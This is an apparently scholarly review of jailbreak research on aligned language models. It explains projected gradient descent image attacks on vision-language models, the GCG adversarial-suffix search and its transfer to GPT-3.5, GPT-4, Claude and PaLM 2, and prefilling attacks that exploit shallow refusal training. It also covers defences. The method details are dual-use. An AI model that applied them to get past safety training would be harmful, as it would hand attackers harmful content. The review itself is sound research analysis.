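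An obvious objection is that the team ran the tests only on GPT-2. They say brute force on larger models would take too much computation. The chart of pass rates in Carlini's slides also has labels for LLaMA and Vicuna, but the paper reports results only for GPT-2. The team answers the objection with the fourth premise, which the earlier results support, since both attacks did better on GPT-2 than on either of the other models in every comparison.

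A more serious difficulty with the same results is that an attack can fail these tests and still be strong enough to elicit toxic text. ARCA passed only 11% of the tests on GPT-2 but produced toxic text from the same model in 67% to 84% of attempts. The relevance of a failed test to the Vicuna results depends on how rare harmful inputs are among all the inputs one could send to Vicuna. If one in a thousand works, the tests were much harder than the real task, and an attack that failed them could still have been good enough for Vicuna. If one in a trillion works, the tests were too easy, and even an attack that passed them might find no harmful inputs. Nobody knew the true figure, so the choice of one in a million was somewhat arbitrary.

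Zimmermann and colleagues had dealt with this by changing as little of the defended model as possible. They point out that an attack's strength depends on the defence, because each defence hinders different attacks. By that reasoning, a test on GPT-2 can't establish how well ARCA searches Vicuna. A test closer to theirs would have used brute force to find rare, harmless outputs of Vicuna, then checked whether ARCA could reproduce them.

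Even so, Carlini and colleagues had to show only that a failed attack shouldn't reassure anyone. Attacks that often miss solutions known to exist are enough to show this. The 2% success rate on unaligned LLaMA supports the same conclusion without relying on the GPT-2 tests.

### The conjecture about stronger attacks

Carlini and colleagues ended by conjecturing that a better search over text may be able to make an aligned language model produce harmful output. They gave two reasons. First, the attacks available then missed solutions that were known to exist. This removes a reason to doubt the conjecture but isn't direct evidence for it. Second, they could break aligned models that also accept pictures by optimizing the picture, which reaches the language model as a series of vectors. Some input vectors therefore cause harmful output, and they suspected that some text does too.

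The step from vectors to text is uncertain because of the same rounding problem that affects soft prompts. Hand-written jailbreaks were arguably better evidence, since they had already shown that some text could make ChatGPT misbehave. It was still unclear whether a program could find such text.

About a month later, in July, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, whose authors include Carlini and Nasr, introduced the GCG search and reported that it made Vicuna attempt 99 of 100 harmful requests. This confirmed the conjecture for Vicuna. The July attack also changed the target, aiming for a reply that began by agreeing to a harmful request instead of one containing a particular toxic phrase. With the new target, even AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, succeeded on 95 of the 100 requests. The low rates in June may therefore owe as much to the choice of target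 as to the weakness of the searches.

Carlini and colleagues wrote that any future attack should at least pass their brute-force tests before researchers treated it as reliable. The main text of the July paper on GCG reports no results on those tests and instead uses a new collection of harmful requests and texts. The tests were largely unnecessary for GCG's attack on Vicuna, because a successful attack already proves that harmful inputs exist. They matter when an attack fails and researchers want to attribute the failure to the model or its defences. In 2025, researchers again found that defences which had looked strong against weak attacks failed against stronger ones.

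## Attacks through images, June 2023

In the second half of their June 2023 paper, Carlini and colleagues attacked chatbots that also accept images. ARCA and GBDA had to search over tokens, but with images the team could change the input gradually, as researchers had long done when attacking image classifiers. The attack succeeded every time on the smaller open models the team used because OpenAI had not yet opened GPT-4's image input to the general public.

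### How a language model reads a picture

A vision-language model usually consists of a language model and two added parts. A vision encoder $g$, often a version of CLIP, turns the picture $x$ into vectors that represent its content. A projector $h$ converts these into vectors of the same length as the language model's token embeddings. The language model then reads them alongside the embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$ of the user's words:

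$$[\,v_1, \dots, v_k,\; e_1, \dots, e_n\,], \qquad (v_1, \dots, v_k) = h(g(x))$$

In MiniGPT-4, a picture takes up 32 positions in the input. The vectors at those positions usually match no token, so a picture acts much like a soft prompt, except that a user can upload it through an ordinary chat window.

The three models in the test differ in how they connect the image encoder to the language model. LLaVA's projector is a single linear layer, and its developers fine-tuned the language model, Vicuna, together with it. MiniGPT-4's developers left Vicuna unchanged and trained only part of a more complex projector. LLaMA-Adapter adds visual information through learned vectors inside the language model.

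Every stage from the pixels to the scores for the next token is differentiable, so one backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel. A stored pixel has only 256 levels of brightness, but rounding it to the nearest level changes it by at most half a level, while rounding a vector to the nearest token can change it drastically.

### Projected gradient descent

Carlini and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on image classifiers. Each step moves the pixels in the direction that lowers the loss, then brings any pixel that has left its permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. If the attacker may change each pixel of the original picture $x_0$ by at most $\varepsilon$, a common form is

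$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t - \alpha \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x_t))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ keeps every pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). The table follows three pixels through one step in the middle of an attack, with $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\varepsilon = 0.03$.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
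| Original value | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Current value | 0.48 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Gradient of the loss | +0.3 | +2.0 | −0.1 |
| After the move | 0.46 | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| After the projection | 0.47 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Pixel 1 had moved too far from its original value, and pixel 3 had become brighter than a pixel can be. Pixel 2 has the largest gradient, but this form of PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so every pixel moves by the same amount before the projection. Other forms use the gradient's size as well and limit the total change to the picture.

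Carlini and colleagues started each attack from an image of random pixels and ran it until it succeeded or reached 500 steps. They set $\varepsilon$ so high that it imposed no real limit. For the loss, they reused the harmful-prefix objective from their text tests, which favours replies that begin with a chosen toxic text.

For targets longer than one token, the program again computes the loss in a single run, using a technique called teacher forcing. It computes the probability of each target token as if the model had already written the earlier target tokens, even if the model would have written something else.

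A low loss under teacher forcing doesn't guarantee that the model will write the target by itself. Suppose one picture gives three target tokens probabilities of 0.3, 0.95 and 0.95, for a loss of 1.31, and another gives them 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, for a loss of 1.38. Under greedy decoding, the second picture always produces the target, because each token has a probability above 0.5. With the first picture, the model may begin with a different token and never reach the other two. The attacker therefore has to check the model's reply as well as the loss.

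### A success rate of 100%

The team used the same collection of toxic phrases and the same source of conversations as in the text tests. MiniGPT-4 appears twice because they attacked two versions of it, one instruction-tuned and one trained with RLHF.

| Model | Attack success rate | Mean $\ell_2$ distortion |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 ± 0.17 |
| Mini GPT-4 (instruction tuning) | 100% | 2.51 ± 1.45 |
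| Mini GPT-4 (RLHF) | 100% | 2.71 ± 2.12 |
| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 ± 0.36 |

The text attacks had made Vicuna produce toxic text in at most 8% of attempts. LLaVA and Mini GPT-4 use Vicuna, so Vicuna's training evidently gave little protection once the attacker could optimize an image.

The $\ell_2$ distortion is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, each on a scale from 0 to 1, a distortion of 3.91 means a typical change of about 0.01 per value. An attacker does not need to keep the change small, because the starting picture is only noise and the result does not have to look harmless. Carlini and colleagues report the distortion to show how easy the attack is, since a small change turned a random picture into one that worked as an attack.

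They also write that LLaVA is 10 times more vulnerable than the other models, but by the averages in their table, attacks on the others needed only about 3 to 4.5 times as much distortion. They don't identify which design choice causes the difference.

In a few further examples, an optimized picture made a model write an abusive letter to a neighbour, although it had answered the same request politely without the picture. A model also gave advice on a violent crime that it had refused to discuss. The team attribute the poor quality of the advice to the model's limited ability.

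### One image for many requests

In the main test, Carlini and colleagues aimed each picture at a particular phrase. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, first posted shortly before, looked for a single picture that would make a model comply with harmful requests in general. They collected 66 derogatory sentences $y_i$ about a gender, a race and humanity as a whole, and minimized

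$$\sum_{i=1}^{66} -\log p(y_i \mid x)$$

over pictures $x$, using 5,000 steps of PGD on eight sentences at a time. The sum contains no harmful requests. Qi and colleagues took the idea from prompt tuning, in which a few examples can adapt a model to a new task, and here the examples were meant to adapt it to harmful behaviour in general.

They tested the pictures on the 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4 with 40 harmful instructions, sampling ten replies to each and judging them by hand. Some pictures started as a photograph of a panda, with a limit $\varepsilon$ on the change to each pixel, and one started as noise with no limit. For comparison, they also optimized 32 text tokens on the same sentences. The table gives the share of replies that contained the requested harmful content.

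| Input before the instruction | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Panda, $\varepsilon = 16/255$ | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Panda, $\varepsilon = 32/255$ | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Panda, $\varepsilon = 64/255$ | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| No limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
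| 32 optimized tokens | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The increase for violence and disinformation is the most interesting result, because none of the 66 sentences gave instructions for a crime or contained medical misinformation. But the first row shows that the model was weakly aligned to begin with, complying about half the time in those two categories. The percentages imply that the last category had only three instructions, so changes in its rate mean little. Over all 40 instructions, the compliance rate works out to about 40% with the ordinary picture and 82% with the unrestricted one.

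A more strongly aligned model was also vulnerable. Qi and colleagues attacked a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, and measured how often it continued 1,225 provocative text prompts with toxic language. The share rose from 9.2% without an attack to 52.3% with one.

The team also tested a defense that added noise to the attack pictures and then used an image generator to restore them. At most settings, this brought MiniGPT-4's toxicity close to its normal level. They didn't test the defense on pictures optimized to survive it.

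### Do the images transfer?

An attacker who wants to use such a picture on a closed chatbot has to build it on an open model. Qi and colleagues report that pictures built on MiniGPT-4 transferred to other models, raising the share of toxic continuations from 34.2% to 57.5% on InstructBLIP, which is also based on Vicuna, and from 9.2% to 17.9% on LLaVA. However, these are the best results from four pictures for each pair of models, and producing more toxic continuations isn't the same as complying with harmful requests.

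Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested jailbreak images on more than 40 open models and found almost no transfer. Each image worked on the model used to build it within 500 optimization steps, whether or not the language model had safety training, but failed on the others, even those with the same vision encoder or language model. Optimizing one image on eight models at once took about as many steps as optimizing it on one, and the resulting image worked on all eight but on no model outside the group.

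The exceptions were nearly identical models. When two models started from the same weights and differed only in some of their training data, a picture built on one raised the other's score for harmful and helpful replies from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the original target. A picture that Schaeffer and colleagues built on eight close relatives of a model usually worked almost perfectly on that model. But it failed on a model whose developers had first trained the projector alone, which suggests that the projector matters a great deal.

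Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that a picture gives the search too much freedom. Their pictures could take about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ values, compared with roughly $10^{100}$ for a 20-token suffix, so the search can easily find a solution that depends on quirks of the models used to build it. They explicitly leave open whether transferable images exist.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. Two models can give the same response to every input but represent it internally in different directions. An attack on the input then transfers between them, but an attack on the internal representation doesn't. They argue that an attack through an image is closer to the second kind because each model has its own projector.

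Their simplest case is a model that computes $w \cdot \phi(x)$ from a representation $\phi(x)$ with $H$ dimensions. A second model gives the same outputs from a representation rotated by a matrix $Q$. Adding $\delta$ to each model's representation changes the first model's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot Q\delta$. If $\delta$ is the best attack of its size on the first model and the rotation is random, the effect on the second is on average about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times as large, or about 1% with 4,096 dimensions, and it is equally likely to help or hinder the attacker.

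Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation, but their experiments support the same conclusion. Soft prompts failed to transfer between independently developed language models, even when the embeddings had the same length, though they transferred between fine-tuned copies of one model. Text suffixes built on two vision-language models worked on some other models up to 100% of the time. When the team optimized the projector's output vectors instead of the pixels, the attack transferred.

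The picture's effect on the vision encoder may matter more when the attacker only wants a wrong answer and does not have to overcome a refusal. In tests with LLaVA, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that pictures designed to spoil captions and answers transferred mainly between models with related encoders.

More recent attacks have partly transferred to other models. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, built one picture using a single open model. Their attack, which also reworded the request, succeeded on an average of 52% of AdvBench requests on five other open models, compared with 6% without an attack. In a separate comparison on four of those models, the new wording succeeded 25% of the time alone and 58% with the picture, so the picture accounts for only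 part of the gain. On three small commercial models, the attack raised the success rate from 20% to 32%.

*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) still lists limited transfer among the main weaknesses of image attacks. With access to the weights, the paper's attack succeeded on 84% to 98% of requests to three recent open models. On GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, its success rate was 25 and 27 percentage points higher than that of an older method that writes the request into the picture. The attack also learns from how target models responded to earlier attack pictures, so this is not strictly transfer.

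### From images to text

Carlini and colleagues base their conjecture about stronger text attacks partly on these adversarial images, which show that some input vectors can overcome the alignment training of LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. But a text prompt can supply only the vectors of real tokens.

In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, suppose a model misbehaves only when it receives a vector within 0.1 of $(0.85, 0.75)$. A picture might produce such a vector, but the nearest token, at $(1, 1)$, is about 0.29 away, so no text would work. A real model accepts far more combinations of tokens, which makes it more likely, but not certain, that one of them works.

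An attack through a picture might also succeed because developers had trained the model to refuse only requests made in text, a case of what Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalization. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, found such a gap in recent models without optimizing any pixels. Requests hidden in a visual code succeeded 40.9% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 10.7% for an equivalent code in text. To the extent that this gap explains the 2023 results, they reveal little about attacks through text. Fine-tuning a language model to read pictures can also weaken its refusals, but that can't explain the results on MiniGPT-4, because its developers did not change Vicuna's weights.

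Qi and colleagues' test of 32 optimized tokens is more direct evidence, though they reported it in a version of their paper that came out after the July suffix attack. The tokens made identity attacks and disinformation more common but violent content less common, and overall compliance rose only from about 40% to 46%. The search for the tokens used AutoPrompt's algorithm and took about 12 times as much computation as the image attack, yet its loss stayed above that of the most tightly restricted image. Qi and colleagues warn that a better search over tokens might narrow the gap.

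The advantage of pictures may come partly from the number of tokens they let an attacker control, as well as from their continuous values. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) attacked Chameleon, a family of models that convert pictures into tokens. They replaced this conversion with a continuous approximation during the search, and the resulting pictures got the models to give harmful information for 72.5% of prompts. The pictures did better than text optimized for the same goal and needed a third of the computation, but the attacker also controlled 50 times as many tokens.

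## The universal suffix attack of July 2023 and what it reused

In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search over text might break aligned models. A month later, Andy Zou, Zifan Wang and colleagues described such a search in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Carlini and Nasr are two of the paper's six authors. Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, credits only the other four. The attack adds an adversarial suffix, about 20 tokens of near-gibberish, to the end of a harmful request. The suffixes worked on most requests to two open models, and some worked on closed commercial chatbots. Almost every part of the method came from earlier research, and Zou and colleagues call their search a minor adjustment of AutoPrompt.

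### An agreeable opening as the target

Carlini and colleagues had searched for inputs that made a model begin its reply with a toxic phrase. Zou and colleagues also optimized for the start of the reply, but their target was an agreement to help followed by a restatement of the request. For the request "Write a poem about rain", the target would be "Sure, here is a poem about rain". In prefix injection, the attacker asks for such an opening in plain words, whereas the suffix attack searches for any tokens that make it likely.

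The restatement keeps the reply on the subject. If the target were only "Sure", the search could succeed with a suffix that changed the topic to something harmless.

Let $x_i$ be a request, $t_i$ its target of $H_i$ tokens, and $s$ the suffix. With the fixed text of the chat template before and after the user's message, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_i(s) = -\sum_{j=1}^{H_i} \log P\big(t_{i,j} \mid P_{\text{pre}} \,\|\, x_i \,\|\, s \,\|\, P_{\text{post}},\; t_{i,1}, \dots, t_{i,j-1}\big)$$

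This is the June loss with a different target. The new target contains no detailed harmful content, so the attack relies on the model to generate it after an affirmative opening. But a response can open affirmatively and refuse in the next sentence, and *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* includes a group of suffixes that failed this way.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

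The search algorithm, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), starts from an arbitrary suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks, and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at every position in the suffix.
2. At each position, use the gradient to shortlist the 256 tokens with the lowest predicted loss.
3. Make 512 copies of the suffix. In each copy, pick one position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
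4. Run the model on all 512 copies and continue with the one that has the lowest true loss.

Step 2 uses HotFlip's linear estimate in another form. The program represents each token as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the token's place in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere, and takes the gradient with respect to that vector. The gradient's entry for token $v$ is $e_v^{\top}\nabla_e \mathcal{L}$, where $e_v$ is the token's embedding. HotFlip also subtracts the current token's value from every candidate's, which doesn't change the ranking.

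Wallace and colleagues had also shortlisted replacements and then checked the true loss, as had AutoPrompt. GCG differs mainly in how it chooses positions. AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG tests replacements across the whole suffix and then picks the best. Suppose the current loss is 2.0 and the best swaps at three positions would give losses of 1.9, 2.3 and 1.2. If AutoPrompt has picked the second position, no swap there can lower the loss, but GCG can find the swap at the third position that lowers it to 1.2.

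A 20-token suffix drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 640,000 possible single-token swaps. The shortlists reduce these to 20 × 256 = 5,120, and GCG measures 512 of them, or a tenth, at each step. It will usually miss the best swap, but it doesn't need to find it. If 50 of the 5,120 swaps lower the loss, the chance that at least one is among the 512 is over 99%. In 500 steps, the search measures 256,000 of about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes.

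Zou and colleagues gave AutoPrompt the same batch size, shortlist size and number of steps as GCG. But a shortlist of 256 tokens at one position allows at most 256 different swaps, so half of a batch of 512 would be repeats. Some of GCG's advantage may therefore come from testing more distinct candidates per step.

### One suffix for many requests and models

To make a suffix universal, the program adds up the losses over several requests and models:

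$$\min_s \; \sum_{m} \sum_{i} \mathcal{L}_i^{(m)}(s)$$

where $m$ runs over the models. Wallace and colleagues had already optimized one trigger over a batch of texts, and some of their triggers over two models. GCG adds up the gradients to make the shortlists and adds up the true losses to choose the winner. Before adding the gradients, the program limits each one to length 1, so a single request can't dominate the sum.

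The program also starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. This gave better results than optimizing for every request from the start. With all 25 training requests and two models in use, each candidate suffix requires 50 runs, so a step takes 25,600 runs.

Models that share a vocabulary are easy to combine, because their one-hot gradients have one entry for each token in that vocabulary. Soft prompts lack this advantage. The team used two sizes of Vicuna, and for one suffix added two sizes of Guanaco, another chat model built on LLaMA.

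### AdvBench

Zou and colleagues made a new test collection, AdvBench, with two parts. One has 500 harmful strings, averaging 16 tokens, and an attack succeeds only if the model outputs the exact string. The other has 500 harmful instructions, which the paper calls behaviours, and any reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success.

The team wrote 100 strings and 50 instructions by hand. They had a version of Vicuna without refusal training generate the rest, showing it five examples at a time and asking for ten more. The result is repetitive. Meade and colleagues note that 25 of the instructions contain "bomb", and they used a more varied subset of 50 in their tests. A suffix that works on new AdvBench instructions may therefore have been optimized on very similar ones.

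The scoring is also loose. The paper allows for human judgment of whether a reply is a real attempt, but Meade and colleagues describe the metric as a brittle check for particular strings.

### The new target and the new search

In the main comparison, the team ran a separate search for each of 100 strings and 100 instructions. For the universal test, they optimized one suffix on 25 instructions and tried it on 100 others. The table lists the success rates.

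| Model | Method | Exact string | Single instruction | 25 training instructions | 100 new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | GBDA | 0% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| | PEZ | 0% | 11% | 4% | 3% |
| | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| | GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | PEZ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
| | GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |

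(The paper's text gives 55% in one place for GCG's exact strings on Llama 2.)

On Vicuna, the new target explains most of the success with harmful instructions. AutoPrompt reached 95% and GCG 99%, a difference that could be chance in a sample of 100. Since AutoPrompt dates from 2020, researchers could have broken Vicuna this way as soon as it appeared. Zou and colleagues suggest that nobody had done so partly because earlier attacks mostly targeted classifiers, and fooling a classifier with gibberish would have proved little.

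The new search matters more for harder tasks, such as making the model produce an exact string, where every token must be correct. An agreeable opening often needs less precision. The paper reports average losses on Vicuna of 0.1 for GCG and 0.5 for AutoPrompt when the target is an exact string. If these are averages per token, as is standard, they correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.90 and 0.61. Over 16 tokens, the probability of the whole string would be about 20% for GCG and 0.03% for AutoPrompt.

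The string and instruction tests differ in more than their targets, however. In the string test, the optimized tokens made up the entire message, while in the instruction test they followed a request that already asked for the harmful content. Choosing a different target also doesn't make up for a poor search method, since GBDA and PEZ hardly worked on either task. On Llama 2, GCG did no better on single instructions (56%) than on exact strings (57%).

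Another strange result is that the universal suffix for Llama 2 succeeded on 84% of new instructions, while the separate searches succeeded on 56%. A suffix that has to work on 25 instructions should be harder to find than one for a single instruction. One possible reason is luck, since the 84% comes from one suffix and another run might have done much worse, while the 56% is an average over 100 searches. AutoPrompt's 35% also comes from one suffix, so the 49-point gap between the two methods is less certain than the number of test instructions suggests.

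### Transfer to commercial chatbots

For the transfer test, Zou and colleagues made two suffixes using the Vicuna models and a third using Vicuna and Guanaco together, then tried the suffixes on 388 new instructions. Claude 1 in the table is Claude Instant, the smaller version.

| Text added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
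| Plain instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of these four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row, which the paper calls an ensemble, gives results for an attacker who can try four suffixes on each request and keep the best reply. No single suffix reached 35% on GPT-4. The paper's text gives higher ensemble figures than the table, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, without explaining the difference. It also claims more than 50% on GPT-4, which the table doesn't support.

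The test for PaLM 2 was even more lenient. The team sampled eight replies for each suffix and counted a success if any of them complied, so the 66% success rate reflects up to 32 attempts per request.

Longer suffixes and longer searches didn't always help. When a prompt included all three suffixes joined together, GPT-4 often replied with a request for clarification. During the search on four models, the success rate on closed models rose in the first half and fell in the second, even though the loss on the open models did not rise. The suffix was probably becoming more specialized to the models used to build it.

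Some of the paper's most striking examples also needed human help. One author spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, which raised the success rate to nearly 100%. The published example for Claude 2 required a word game before the harmful request. Automatic search alone succeeded on only about 8 of 388 requests to that model.

### Did the suffixes transfer because Vicuna imitated ChatGPT?

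Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and research on images had found that attacks transfer better between a model and its distilled copy than between independent models. Zou and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the suffixes worked so well on GPT-3.5. If so, the suffixes' low success rate on Claude 2 would be weaker evidence of its robustness, because none of the source models had learned from Claude.

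They proposed testing this explanation with models distilled from Claude and GPT-4. One of their charts partly tests it, showing that a suffix built on LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs transferred better than suffixes from other sources. But the chart averages results over a group of closed models, so it doesn't show whether the suffix worked especially well on Claude, which the explanation predicts.

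*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports a more direct experiment, which compared jailbreaks built on a student model before and after it was distilled from a target model. Those built after distillation transferred better, even when the training data contained none of the target's responses to harmful instructions. Imitating harmless answers can therefore be enough to make two models vulnerable to some of the same attacks. This supports the ChatGPT explanation but doesn't show how much of the 86.6% it accounts for. That explanation also can't easily explain transfer to PaLM 2, which came from another company.

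### Later tests of transfer

Meade and colleagues repeated the searches with the same three sets of source models, making three suffixes for each set. They measured how much adding a suffix increased harmful replies, as judged by Llama Guard, a trained classifier. The average increase was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B Chat and one version of Starling, all of which had received preference training. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4. They draw no firm conclusion from either closed model, because OpenAI could have patched the models or added filters.

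Suffixes built on Llama 2 7B Chat also failed on the 13B version, and suffixes built on the 13B version failed on the 7B. When Meade and colleagues optimized three suffixes on both models at once, two of the three produced no harmful replies from either model. Such variation between runs makes results from one or two suffixes unreliable. They claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, not that such suffixes are impossible.

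By contrast, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* describes GCG suffixes as inherently universal and transferable, even when the search used one model and one request. The disagreement is partly about whether to judge by the best suffix or a typical one. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* reports the full range of success rates for 1,200 suffixes built on Google's Gemma 2 2B, each for a single instruction. On 741 instructions, most suffixes succeeded more than 2% of the time, and the strongest succeeded between 20% and 60% of the time. A researcher who runs only three searches may therefore miss the strong suffixes, even though an attacker could find the one they need by running many more.

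Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for properties that predict transfer. They made 10,000 suffixes on each of four small open models, 100 for each of 100 requests. Some suffixes failed on the request used to build them but worked on others. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 1B transferred better to Qwen 2.5 3B than Qwen's did to Llama, which was the harder of the two to attack.

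Their analysis uses a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average internal vectors for harmful and harmless requests:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Adding this vector inside the model can make it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it can make it answer harmful ones. A suffix's push is how much it reduces the component along $v$:

$$\text{push} = a_{\text{request}} \cdot v - a_{\text{request+suffix}} \cdot v$$

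For example, suppose $v = (1, 0)$ and a suffix moves the internal vector from $(3, 1)$ to $(1, 2)$. The push is 2, and the vector also moves by 1 at right angles to $v$.

Suffixes transferred more often when they pushed the model's activations further away from the refusal direction, and when the request itself lay less far along that direction. Movement perpendicular to the refusal direction mattered less, and its effect varied by model. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained at most about 5% of the variation. These results help explain how a single string can work on unrelated subjects, since it may weaken a general signal of harmfulness that many requests share.

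### Refusal training and the first few tokens

The agreeable opening is an effective target partly because refusal training mostly changes how a reply begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. For a harmful reply $h$ to a request $x$, the probability is

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_2, h_3, \dots \mid x, h_1)$$

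Suppose that before safety training, the first token of a harmful reply has a probability of 0.5, and the rest of the reply has a probability of 0.8 once that token appears. If training reduces the first probability to 0.0001 and leaves the second unchanged, the harmful reply becomes 5,000 times less likely. But an attacker who can make the model produce the first token still has an 80% chance of getting the rest.

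Qi and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When they forced the base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, to start its replies with a refusal, harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the refusal's wording. Even a model without safety training has learned that a refusal is rarely followed by the help requested.

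The team also used KL divergence to compare the next-token probabilities of the aligned and base models at each position in a harmful answer. The difference was much larger at the first few tokens than later. When they started Llama 2 Chat's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer (prefilling), the model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. With 20 tokens, the rate was 56.1%.

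They attribute the problem to the training data. People who write example refusals don't start with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. In RLHF, a model that has learned to refuse immediately almost never generates a harmful opening, so the reward model has little chance to penalize what follows.

To test the explanation, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 Chat further on 256 examples, many of which began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. A second set of ordinary instructions helped to preserve the model's usefulness. GPT-4 judged the attacks:

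| Attack | Original model | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, same 330 instructions | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The extra training nearly eliminated the prefilling attacks, with little loss in general performance. This is good evidence that shallow training had caused the weakness to prefilling. But GCG still succeeded almost one time in five, so shallow training can't be the whole reason suffixes work.

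Later work tries to defend models using the first tokens of their replies. According to *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025), one earlier defence protects only the first two tokens and another only the first five. The paper argues that such methods often need manual tuning and make unstable decisions about borderline requests.

Models also appear to retain information about harmfulness after they start to comply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and examined the model's internal vectors at that point. Harmful and harmless replies became easier to tell apart as they got longer. A defence could use this to stop an answer midway, even if a suffix had made the model begin by complying.

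*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. Its defence has the model write an assessment and an explicit decision before it answers. Training then changes the model's probabilities throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, instead of only at the first words of a refusal.

### How a suffix influences the reply

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* found that GCG suffixes work mainly through the template tokens just before the reply, which a chatbot user can't change. Models pass information between positions through a mechanism called attention. When the researchers blocked attention from these tokens to the suffix in 1,000 successful attacks on Gemma 2, nearly all the attacks failed. Blocking attention to the suffix from other parts of the text had much less effect.

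To test whether the suffix needs this connection only to produce the agreeable opening, the researchers supplied the opening themselves and blocked the connection. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed. Prefilling also worked better with a GCG suffix than without one. A suffix therefore does more than produce the opening that the loss targets, which may be why deeper refusal training stopped prefilling better than it stopped GCG.

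The reverse experiment also worked. The researchers took pairs of prompts with the same instruction, one that had succeeded and one that had failed. When they copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful prompt into the failed one, most of the failed prompts succeeded.

They then measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the last template token. GCG suffixes contributed over one and a half times as much as other kinds of added text, including hand-written jailbreaks. The harmful instruction contributed very little, but the model can still answer it because each new token of the reply can draw on it directly. More universal suffixes tended to contribute more. Rewarding this contribution during the search made suffixes up to five times as universal without extra computation. Suppressing it inside the model at least halved the attacks' success rate and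 made the model only slightly less useful.

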